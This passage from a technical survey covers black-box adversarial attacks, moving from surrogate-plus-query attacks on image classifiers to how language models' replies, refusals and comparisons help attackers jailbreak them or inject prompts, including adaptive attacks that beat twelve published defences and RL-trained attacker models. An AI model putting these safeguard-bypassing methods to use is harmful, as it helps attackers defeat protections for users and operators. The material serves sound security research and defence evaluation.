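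Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from -1, but their table has one exception, a test on DeepSeek-R1 with a p-value of 0.039. This is weak evidence against the pattern, since about one test in twenty would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if every true slope were -1.

The pattern doesn't confirm the theorem, because the correct bound also has a slope of -1. The theorem and the correct bound differ in how the number of queries should depend on the error rate the attacker will accept, and the paper reports no test of that.

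The theorem also concerns a fixed secret that the attacker wants to guess, whereas in the experiments $T$ is whether a particular reply counts as a success, which changes from one attempt to the next. The attacker needs to produce a success, not guess whether one occurred, since the reply usually shows that. After a thousand refusals, an attacker knows the value of $T$ for every attempt but may be no closer to a jailbreak.

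This choice of $T$ could produce part of the pattern by itself. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the outcome has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so no reply can reveal more than that about it. If one in 30 succeeds, the limit is 0.21 bits. An attacker who learns nothing from the replies would need about 1,000 attempts in the first case and 30 in the second. On a log-log plot of attempts against these limits, the line through the two points has a slope of -1.2. The size of this effect depends on the mix of successes and failures in the data used to estimate leakage. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the non-adaptive attack should have shown a similar slope.

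The researchers also made the models' replies less random. Leakage fell and attacks took more queries, but attacks also needed more queries than before at the same estimated leakage. The estimated number of bits therefore isn't enough to predict how many queries an attack will need. The experiments are better evidence that adaptive attackers benefit from seeing more of a model's output than that a particular number of bits leads to a particular level of success.

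## Combining a surrogate model with queries to the target

An attacker can use a surrogate to find a direction in which to change an image without querying the target, but needs queries to check that the change works on the target. Each query reveals little about how the target reacts to changes in the image's 150,528 colour values, so hybrid attacks combine queries with a surrogate.

### What a surrogate saves

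Suppose a surrogate's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Under the square-root rule for random directions, a score-based attacker needs about 1,500 pairs of queries, or 3,000 queries, to estimate the target's gradient equally well. A hybrid attacker needs only two queries, because they can compute the surrogate's gradient on their own machine and then query the target one step forwards and one step backwards along it. The two results show whether the direction has the right sign and how much the target's score changes along it.

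The attacker can then add random directions. If each direction gets a weight in proportion to its measured effect, the squared cosines roughly add up. For a surrogate with cosine $a$ and $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions,

$$\cos^2\varphi \approx a^2 + (1-a^2)\,\frac{n}{d}$$

| Pairs of queries on random directions | Cosine without the surrogate | Cosine with the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.10 |
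| 50 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 1,505 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The surrogate helps most at the start of an attack and can hinder it later, because its error repeats at every step while random errors mostly cancel. Suppose the target's gradient stays constant and the attacker takes 100 steps, each combining the surrogate with 50 new random directions, weighted as above. The surrogate dominates every step, so the total change still has a cosine of only about 0.10 with the gradient. The same 5,000 random directions without the surrogate would reach 0.18. An attacker with many queries should therefore rely on the surrogate less as the search goes on.

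### Starting from a transferred input

The simplest hybrid runs two existing attacks one after the other:

1. Make an adversarial image on the surrogates, as in a transfer attack.
2. Send it to the target, and stop if it works.
3. If it fails, continue with a query attack, which can start from the failed image.

*SoK* tested a version of this that uses Square Attack for the last step. The target was a ResNet-50, and the attacker had four other ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. The attack had to make the target output a randomly chosen wrong label while changing each colour value by at most 0.05.

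| Attack | Use of the four surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | To choose search directions | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | To make the first image | 100% | 117 |

The first two results match those that Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) published in *Diversity Can Be Transferred* to show the advantage of their own method, ODS-RGF. They gave surrogates to ODS-RGF but not to Square Attack. When Square Attack also had surrogates, it needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF.

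The average of 117 queries probably combines images that transferred and took a single query with images that failed to transfer and took many more. If each failure took the usual 2,317 queries, only about 5% of the images failed to transfer. The share may be higher if Square Attack needed fewer queries when it started from the transferred image.

### Searching along the surrogates' directions

Tashiro and colleagues' method, output diversified sampling (ODS), replaces the random directions in a query attack with directions from surrogates. In its simplest score-based form, it works like this:

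1. Pick a surrogate at random and give each of its labels a random weight between -1 and 1.
2. Compute the change to the image that most increases the weighted sum of the surrogate's label scores.
3. Send the target an image moved a short way in this direction. If that doesn't help, try the opposite direction.
4. Keep a step that helps, and repeat.

ODS directions are chosen to change the surrogate's output, and they usually change the target's as well, whereas a random pattern of pixels hardly changes a classifier's output. On 300 ImageNet images, ODS cut the average number of queries for SimBA, a simple random search, from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. When the surrogates were untrained networks, the directions no longer produced varied outputs on the target.

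Search directions from a surrogate model don't always beat a good search without them. In untargeted attacks that limited how much each colour value could change, ODS-RGF, which uses a surrogate, needed 78 queries on average, while Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, needed 60.

Other attackers train a network on the surrogates to generate perturbations, then search over the network's much shorter input. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, a 2026 paper on image transformations, notes that many such methods depend on how well attacks on the surrogates transfer, or on extra training for each type of attack.

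*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to attackers who see only labels. Its method, Prior-OPT, is a ray search like RayS, but it can turn the ray in any direction. It tests small random turns of the ray with one query each and merges the results into a single direction. It then uses binary searches to measure how much the distance to the boundary changes when the ray turns in that direction or in each surrogate's direction. These measurements determine how much weight each direction gets.

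According to their formulas, one surrogate improves the estimate if its cosine with the true direction exceeds about 0.002 for an image of this size. This threshold assumes equal numbers of directions, not equal numbers of queries, and the binary searches use extra queries. A well-matched surrogate still gave a large gain. On a ResNet-101 target, adding a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced the average length of the change to the image after 2,000 queries from 21.2 to 7.1.

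### Reweighting the surrogates

The target's answers can also show which surrogates to trust. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, use them to adjust the weights of 20 surrogates in an attack called BASES:

1. Give all surrogates equal weight, and run projected gradient descent on the weighted sum of their losses.
2. Send the finished image to the target, and stop if it works.
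3. Pick one surrogate and make two new images, one with its weight raised and one with its weight lowered.
4. Send both images, keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target, and move on to another surrogate.

The table shows results for targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. TREMBA and GFCS are earlier hybrids.

| Attack | Numbers to search over | VGG-19: success | VGG-19: average queries | DenseNet-121: success | DenseNet-121: average queries |
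|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 89.2% | 92 | 90.5% | 70 |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 89.1% | 101 | 95.2% | 76 |
| BASES | 20 | 95.9% | 3.0 | 99.4% | 1.8 |

Searching over weights takes few queries, partly because there are few weights. By the square-root rule, testing one direction gives a typical cosine of 0.22 in 20 dimensions, compared with 0.0026 in 150,528. The candidates are also much better, because almost any choice of weights produces an image that already fools the surrogates, which a random pattern of pixels almost never does.

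Cai and colleagues also tried replacing the queries with the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, which only a white-box attacker could compute. The results were about the same, so within this small search, full access to the target added almost nothing to what an attacker could learn from a few scores.

However, the attacker can reach only images that some mixture of the surrogates would produce, so the surrogates have to be varied. In this test, several were closely related to the targets, including two other VGG and two other DenseNet models. With ten surrogates, the attack succeeded on DenseNet-121 98% of the time, but it was much less effective with four. Computing time also grows with the number of surrogates, from about 2.4 seconds per image with four to 18 seconds with 20.

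BASES also worked on Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose design and training data the researchers didn't know. It changed the top label on 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 12/255. Changing the top label was an easy goal, because the service returns about ten labels per image and several of them may be correct.

### Trying surrogates one at a time

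Averaging surrogates suits a transfer attacker, who can't find out which of them resembles the target. An attacker with queries can instead attack one surrogate at a time and check which of the resulting images fool the target. Each image then has to fool only one surrogate and the target, rather than all the surrogates.

*Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents DSA, a label-only attack based on this idea. DSA adds a little noise to the original image, picks a surrogate to attack and sends the result to the target. Each improvement makes it more likely to pick that surrogate again and lowers the limit on the size of the next change. The researchers tested DSA on image services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, using 20 images and up to 1,000 queries per image. With a limit on the total length of the change, it succeeded on 90% to 100%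 of images. The average number of queries ranged from 30 to 171, including failed attempts.

Further tests on an ImageNet classifier showed where the gain came from.

| Version of the attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only search without surrogates | 78.0% | 2,059 |
| The same search, starting from one transferred image | 78.6% | 1,492 |
| Many transferred images, surrogates picked at random | 98.9% | 106 |
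| Many transferred images, surrogates picked by past success | 99.1% | 91 |

Most of the benefit came from trying many different candidates. Learning which surrogate to use helped only a little, at least with three surrogates. A single transferred image gave a small gain, which shows that the success of Suya and colleagues' simple hybrid depends on how often the first image transfers and which search follows it.

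### Retraining a surrogate around one image

An attacker can also use the answers to train a new surrogate. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, copy the target only in the neighbourhood of the image they want to alter:

1. From 10,000 random images, choose the 299 closest to the original. Ask the target to label them, and train a small surrogate on these answers and the original image.
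2. Attack the surrogate and send the result to the target.
3. If it fails, add the failed image and the target's answer to the training data. Restrict the search to a smaller region around that image, retrain the surrogate and try again.

Chistyakova and Pautov report that this method outperformed existing black-box attacks on ImageNet. They also prove that it finds an adversarial image within a fixed number of rounds, assuming that the surrogate reproduces the target's label, with a margin of confidence, on every image in the surrogate's training data and that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in each round.

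These conditions can't hold for every target, because some models withstand all changes within the budget. For such a target, either the surrogate will fail to match the target's answers or the attack on the surrogate will eventually fail. An attacker can't know in advance whether the guarantee applies.

### Copying the whole model

In *model extraction*, the attacker uses queries to build a general copy of the target, then attacks the copy with full access to its weights. The copy must share enough of the target's weaknesses, but it doesn't have to agree with the target on every input. Once the copy is good enough, the attacker can prepare any number of inputs without querying the target again.

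Extracting a surrogate from the target can take millions of queries. Suya and colleagues cite DiSGUIDE, an extraction method that needs no training data of its own and uses at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Shen and colleagues give typical prices of \$0.30 to \$1.50 per 1,000 requests and limits of 120 to 1,800 requests per minute. At those rates, 4 million queries would cost \$1,200 to \$6,000 and take between a day and a half and 23 days. Square Attack averaged 147 queries per image in Krone and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, so 4 million queries would be enough to attack about 27,000 images directly.

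Stopping extraction early can leave the attacker worse off than using an existing model. Shen and colleagues gave two extraction methods, DaST and DST, 4,000 queries each on CIFAR-10 targets. The resulting untargeted attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, succeeded on 13% to 31% of images. A transfer attack from a single ready-made surrogate, trained on different images of the same classes, succeeded on 73% to 93% without any feedback from the target. Extraction makes most sense for attackers who want to attack many inputs, have no suitable surrogate, or expect to lose access to the target.

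### When the surrogate is a poor match

A mismatch between surrogate and target usually reduces the number of queries saved before it reduces the success rate. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured this with CG-Attack, a score-based hybrid. CG-Attack first trains a generator on the surrogates to propose perturbations for a given image. During the attack, it keeps most of the generator fixed and uses the target's scores to adjust the centre and spread of the proposals. The table compares CG-Attack with SignHunter, which uses no surrogates, in untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet.

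| Surrogates' training data | CG-Attack: average queries | CG-Attack: median queries | SignHunter: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training images | 43 | 1 | 214 |
| Other images of the same classes | 89 | 1 | 156 |
| Images of entirely different classes | 132 | 21 | 150 |

SignHunter and CG-Attack both succeeded on at least 98% of images in every row. SignHunter's results change because the researchers trained the target on only half of the data in the last two tests. CG-Attack's average advantage over SignHunter shrinks from a factor of five to almost nothing.

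Feng and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With ordinary surrogates, CG-Attack succeeded on 58.5% of images, about the same as SignHunter's 58.1%. CG-Attack's success rate rose to 64.3% when the surrogate was also adversarially trained.

Surrogates trained on classes other than those under attack can still help a weaker search considerably. Tashiro and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes that didn't overlap with those in their attack and used them to guide the Boundary Attack, the label-only random walk. After 10,000 queries, the median length of the change to the image in untargeted attacks was 0.98, compared with 4.30 without surrogates and 0.57 with surrogates trained on the full dataset. Surrogates trained on unrelated images are evidently still useful for predicting which changes affect other classifiers.

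A surrogate sometimes makes the final result worse. Ma and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, which has a very different design from a ResNet. The table gives the average length of the change in untargeted attacks, where smaller is better. The first row is Sign-OPT, the method they built Prior-OPT on.

| Surrogates | 1,000 queries | 2,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
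| None | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50 and ConViT | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The ResNet-50 surrogate helped at first, but by 5,000 queries it was making the attack slightly worse. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a surrogate's repeated error eventually outweighs its initial benefit, although the extra binary searches may also have contributed. Adding ConViT, which is itself a kind of vision transformer, improved the attack throughout.

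The harm from a bad surrogate also depends on whether the attack can work without it. Shen and colleagues tested DSA and an older hybrid, Prism, with the same single CIFAR-10 surrogate. In targeted attacks with a limit on the total length of the change, Prism never succeeded within 4,000 queries, while DSA succeeded on at least 97.6% of images. Prism needs the surrogate's gradient to improve its image, whereas DSA switches to an ordinary label-only search when its transferred candidates aren't good enough.

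### How few answers can be enough

On VGG-19, the first image from BASES, made with equal weights, produced the chosen label 54% of the time, and the success rate rose to 96% within 50 queries. If no fixed attack does better than 54%, the counting argument shows that reaching 96% requires at least one yes-or-no answer. BASES used three queries on average, which is close to that minimum. CG-Attack's median of one query means that its first proposal fooled the target on at least half of the images it eventually broke. For those images, the attacker learned from the answer only that the attack had worked.

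The attacker needs so few queries only because the surrogates share the target's weaknesses. Cai and colleagues prepared a series of images with BASES, using VGG-19 as a stand-in for the target, and tried them in turn on six other classifiers. They succeeded almost every time on five of these, but only 63% of the time on a vision transformer, whose design differs from that of most of the surrogates. If no mixture of the surrogates gives an image that fools the target, further queries to adjust the mixture can't find one. The attacker then needs different surrogates or has to search over the pixels directly, as in an ordinary query attack, which takes many more queries.

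## What a language model's replies give away to an attacker

Image classifiers return a label or a set of scores, while language models return text, and services differ in what else they include with it. The same levels of feedback apply to both, since log-probabilities work like scores and a refusal or blocked reply works like a label. Ordinary text lies between these two levels, but it can carry much more information than either.

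### Scores, verdicts and text

A language model writes its reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An attacker who can read the logarithms of these probabilities can add them up to find how likely the model is to give a particular reply:

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_T \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

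Suppose a change to the input raises the chance of the reply the attacker wants from 0.1% to 0.2%. An attacker who can see the log-probabilities of that reply's tokens can detect the improvement immediately. An attacker who sees only whether each reply succeeded would need about 12,000 replies to each version of the input to be fairly sure that the change helped. That many replies would include roughly 12 successes for the original input and 24 for the changed one.

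Few services return log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fun-tuning* that Cohere and GooseAI did, while OpenAI gave only the 20 highest at each step and some other services gave none. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) also treats 20 as the usual maximum. A list this short leaves out most of the tokens that matter to an attacker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracked tokens linked to refusing or complying with a request, and found that the top 20 contained only 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5% to 2.6% of the compliance tokens. Targeted attacks on image classifiers face the same difficulty when the classifier returns only its top-k scores.

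Even a short list of exposed log-probabilities can help an attacker who has other information. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) combined such log-probabilities with a reward signal the attacker had extracted beforehand. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, the attack succeeded on 75.2% of harmful requests from one benchmark, compared with 52.8% for an adversarial suffix.

Google's fine-tuning service lets customers train Gemini models on their own data and reports loss values. Labunets and colleagues used these values as a noisy substitute for log-probabilities, and their prompt injections succeeded 65% to 82% of the time. Google restricted the service's settings in April 2025.

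At the other extreme, the attacker learns only whether the system blocked the request. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that this single bit per query can be enough to defeat state-of-the-art safeguard classifiers.

An ordinary reply can show whether the model misread the input, recognised an attack or did part of what the attacker wanted, even though it contains no probabilities. Visible reasoning can show more, and in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments it greatly reduced the number of queries an attack needed.

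### Comparisons in place of scores

*Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets something like a score from a model that returns only text. The attacker has the target compare two versions of an input and pick the one closer to the attacker's goal. If the target picks the new version, the search continues from there. The attacker needs neither log-probabilities nor a surrogate model.

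Like a yes-or-no verdict, a comparison carries at most one bit, but it can be informative even far from the decision boundary, where labels are not. Accurate comparisons would be enough to run Square Attack, which uses scores only to check whether a new image is better than the best one so far.

Zhang and colleagues checked the accuracy of these comparisons on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight vision-language model whose true scores they could read. They first had it rate its own confidence from 1 to 100. During an attack, the ratings were mostly 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to show gradual progress. The researchers saw the same problem in commercial models. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) had earlier used models' self-reported confidence to guide attacks.

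Comparisons worked better. The model's choices agreed with the true scores on average, and it accepted a worse image only when the two scores were close. More often, it rejected a better image, which slows the search but doesn't undo its progress. If the model accepts only half of the improvements, the attacker needs about twice as many queries.

### Results on images

The researchers tested the method on 57 ImageNet images that every target had identified correctly. They allowed 1,000 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 32/255. An attack succeeded if the target's reply said that the object shown in the image was not there. The proposed changes came from Square Attack, and the transferred images came from three CLIP models.

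| Target | Transfer alone | Comparisons alone | Transfer, then comparisons | Log-probabilities alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 31.6% | 26.3% | 64.9% | Not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 49.1% | 14.0% | 56.1% | Not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 35.1% | 45.6% | 59.6% | Not available |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.9% | 35.1% | 80.7% | Not available |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 50.8% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
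| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.5% | 47.4% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 21.0% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 66.6% | 5.3% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 63.2% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 57.9% | 26.3% | 71.9% | 45.6% |

Transfer alone beat comparisons alone on every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, so querying the target does not always help an attacker more than a good surrogate does. Combining the two usually worked better than either alone. On Claude Opus 4, transfer fooled the model on 18 images, comparisons on 15, and the combination on 37. Used separately, the two methods fooled it on at most 33 different images, so the combination worked on at least four where neither had worked alone.

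Combining transfer with the comparisons helped most on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, the two models with the lowest transfer rates. Transfer worked much better on the GPT models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI's image encoders closely resemble the public CLIP models. Transfer alone fooled GPT-5 mini on 41 images, and the comparisons added a net five. The sample is small, so differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

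The budget of 32/255 is also four times the common 8/255, which makes the results look stronger than they would under the usual limits. Changes of this size can be plainly visible. In one published example, the target's explanation for its choice mentioned a purple square over the middle of the fish, so some attacks may have succeeded partly by covering the object.

For most models that exposed log-probabilities, attacks that used them succeeded much more often than attacks that used comparisons. Against GPT-4o mini, the success rate was 87.7% with log-probabilities and 50.8% with comparisons. Llama-3.2-90B was the exception.

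Zhang and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, in which the model had to report a chosen object and not the original one. Comparisons didn't work on the Qwen and Llama models, which couldn't reliably identify which image was closer to this more complicated goal. The largest improvement was on GPT-5 mini, where comparisons raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0%.

### Results on text

On text, comparisons did about as well as log-probabilities, or better. The table gives some of the results from 56 prompt-injection cases and 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries per jailbreak.

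| Attack and target | Before the search | With log-probabilities | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Prompt injection, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| Prompt injection, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | Not available | 62.5% |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
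| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% |

The gap between the two signals is largest on GPT-4.1 mini. The log-probability attack is designed to make the reply begin with words of agreement, and Zhang and colleagues think this may trigger the model's defences. If so, the log-probabilities were precise but did not measure progress towards the attacker's goal. A comparison is less precise but can refer to that goal directly, and the target is more likely to treat it as harmless.

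The attacker also started with a lot of information, because the jailbreaks in the table began from text that earlier researchers had designed for each model. When the search began from random text instead, the success rate on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78%, and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9. On Llama-3.1-70B, the random start made almost no difference.

The experiments also lack an important control in which an attacker tries the same number of random changes without using the comparisons. Successful jailbreaks of GPT-4.1 mini took 4.9 queries on average, enough for only a few comparisons. Repeated attempts can raise a success rate even when the attacker learns nothing from them, so the text results don't show how much of the gain came from the target's answers.

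The method fails when the target doesn't give useful comparisons. Qwen2.5-VL-3B always chose the first of two images, even when the researchers swapped them, so comparisons added nothing to transfer on that model. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare jailbreaks, though it did compare prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model in the jailbreak test, and attacks on it took 79.3 queries on average.

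### Do more capable models give away more?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack through their comparisons because those comparisons are better. Their Qwen results are the best evidence for this explanation. The largest Qwen model was slightly harder to fool than the smaller ones when the attack used log-probabilities, but far easier when it used comparisons. The comparison attack achieved 6% of the log-probability attack's success rate on the smallest model, 22% on the middle one and 57% on the largest. The larger models therefore seem to have given the attacker better comparisons, rather than simply being easier to fool.

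The evidence that they are more vulnerable overall is weaker. The two Llama models differed by a single image. GPT-5 mini was harder to attack with comparisons than the older GPT-4o mini, and Claude Opus 4 was harder than Claude Haiku 3.5. In the jailbreak test, the success rate fell from 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.

A capable model can be good at both comparing inputs and resisting attacks, and developers can train it to refuse to make the comparison. Attack success rates mix these effects. Zhang and colleagues published a check of the comparisons against true scores for only one model, so a better test would repeat that check on models of many sizes.

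### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The defences added protective instructions, trained the model on examples of attacks, filtered suspicious text, or relied on a secret check. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, often using a fixed set of known attacks.

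Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks instead, choosing from four methods for each defence:

- following gradients
- reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding attempts that do well
- a search in which a language model revises earlier attempts
- a competition with more than 500 human participants

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, Spotlighting, marks certain text so that the model can tell the user's instructions from outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

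Knowing how a defence works can also help an attacker. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Without access to the weights, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know this, and 95% when the attacker had a full description of the defence.

The choice of model affected the search's success rate as much as some of the defences did. Without any added defence, the search succeeded in every test case on Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 75% of cases on GPT-5 Mini. With defences added, its success rate on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, out of a maximum of 800.

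In each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search, with only one run at each, succeeded in 69%. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% succeeded, depending on the model. The humans' perfect combined score therefore reflects the number and variety of people trying, as well as their skill.

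Participants also received unusually rich feedback. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, revise their text and try again.

### Why gradients were less dependable for text

Gradients are the most detailed information an attacker can have, yet Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. One reason is that text can't change by small amounts. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of a possible replacement, the gradient $g$ predicts

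$$L(e') \approx L(e) + (e'-e)\cdot g$$

For a loss that is $\beta$-smooth, the gradient's estimate of how the loss changes when the input moves from $e$ to $e'$ can be off by as much as $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta\|e'-e\|^2$. An attacker altering an image can keep this error small by taking small steps, but altering text means jumping from one token to another, and the vocabulary determines how far apart they are. The gradient may therefore point to a replacement that doesn't help.

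Attackers deal with this by using the gradient to choose candidates and then running the model to test them. Nasr and colleagues note that the standard method takes 500 steps of 512 tests each to optimise about 20 tokens. That is 256,000 runs of the model. Their own search uses at most 800 queries, although the two methods often have different goals.

The other reason is that attackers need a numerical goal to compute a gradient. They usually choose the probability of a particular piece of text, but a reply can begin with that text and still be useless to them, or give them what they want in different words. Nasr and colleagues found that log-probabilities, which measure the same thing, weren't a useful score for their search. Knowing only whether each attempt succeeded wasn't enough either, because nearly all early attempts fail and this doesn't show which failures came closest.

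They instead gave the attacking model the target's replies and another model's rating of its progress. A reply can show why an attempt failed, so the next attempt can take a different approach. A gradient only helps compare replacements for tokens in the current attempt.

However, Nasr and colleagues didn't directly compare gradients with replies. They used gradients against only one of the 12 defences, where gradient attacks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement-learning attacks also relied partly on perplexity, a measure calculated from log-probabilities. When they attacked filters, the search had access to the filter's confidence score. The high success rates therefore come from attacks with different levels of access, and they don't show that replies alone would have been enough in every case.

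Gradient methods have also improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new gradient-based algorithms. The best one made the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign produce a chosen word in every test case, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. Against a safety-filter model from OpenAI, success rose from 48% to 80%. Part of the earlier weakness evidently came from the algorithms rather than the information they used.

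Ranking attackers by their access to the model correctly orders the best attacks possible at each level of access, since an attacker with the weights can also read the model's replies. But the ranking doesn't predict which existing attack will do best, especially when gradients or log-probabilities measure something other than the attacker's goal.

### When every attempt fails

Verdicts can become useless against a robust model. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, studied reinforcement-learning attacks that learn only whether each prompt injection succeeded. The attack makes $K$ attempts at the same task and compares the successes with the failures. If all of them have the same result, it learns nothing. When each attempt independently succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of getting a mixed result is

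$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

The table applies this to groups of ten attempts.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that ten attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

Yin and colleagues found that existing methods for training an attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, two recent OpenAI models, never succeeded. They then trained the attacker on less robust models first, so that it would sometimes succeed against the next model and could learn from that model's verdicts. With ten attempts per task, it eventually succeeded on 93.8% of tasks against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

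More detailed feedback can also help with this problem. *Learning to Inject* (2026) added a learned measure of progress to the usual verdicts. Removing this measure lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points on an easy target, but the measure was critical on the more robust GPT-5-nano.

Yin and colleagues also tested their attacker on six models that it hadn't trained against. With ten attempts per task, it did best against DeepSeek-v4-flash, where it succeeded on 95.4% of tasks, and worst against Gemini-3.6-flash, where it managed 21.8%. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded on 47.3%. The attacker is a model that writes a new attack for each task, which may make it more adaptable to new targets than the fixed suffixes in earlier studies.

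They then continued training the attacker on verdicts from one of these models, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, and tested it on that model and its successor.

| Target | Before: one attempt | Before: ten attempts | After: one attempt | After: ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | 61.9% | 82.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 6.7% | 22.0% | 45.4% | 73.9% |

This measures fairly directly how much feedback from the target adds to transfer. Extra attempts couldn't have replaced that feedback. Ten attempts by the original attacker on Muse-Spark-1.2 succeeded on 35.5% of tasks, whereas they would have succeeded on about 78% if each attempt had had an independent 14.2% chance. What the attacker learned also carried over to Muse-Spark-1.3, so information about one version of a model can remain useful after the owner replaces it.

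In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated the value of feedback from the value of repeated attempts. They gave the same attacking model the same number of queries in two settings, one where its attempts were independent and one where it could see the results of each attempt before making the next. The model succeeded more often with feedback, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. Besides the target's text, the feedback could include log-probabilities and ratings from other models.

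GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack in this way. Attacks that an early version found against one of nine targets didn't always transfer well to the others. GPT-Red had learned to look for the particular weaknesses of each target. It also attacked an AI system that ran a real vending machine, after practising on a simulation of it, and achieved all three of its goals, including changing the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The simulation let GPT-Red learn from failed attacks without revealing them to the real system's operator.

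The same team reports that GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in one set of prompt-injection scenarios, even though it could see the model's replies. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low rate may partly reflect that training. In different scenarios, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts against GPT-5.6-Terra and 69.6% against GPT-5.6-Luna.

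## What a model's owner can withhold or detect

A model's owner can control what the model returns, how often and to whom, but can't stop an attacker from downloading surrogates. Most of these controls leave the model unchanged and withhold information that query attacks use.

### Returning labels instead of scores

If a service returns only labels, an attacker has to use a decision-based attack, which usually takes more queries. But honest users also lose the confidence scores, which they may need to decide which results to check by hand. Rounding the scores is a milder measure that hides only small improvements from the attacker.

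Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, tested how much such measures help. The targets were detectors that judge whether an image is a real photograph or the work of one of four AI image generators. Two were small classifiers trained on the output of CLIP, the public image encoder, and the third was a ready-made detector that also uses CLIP. The attack was a hybrid:

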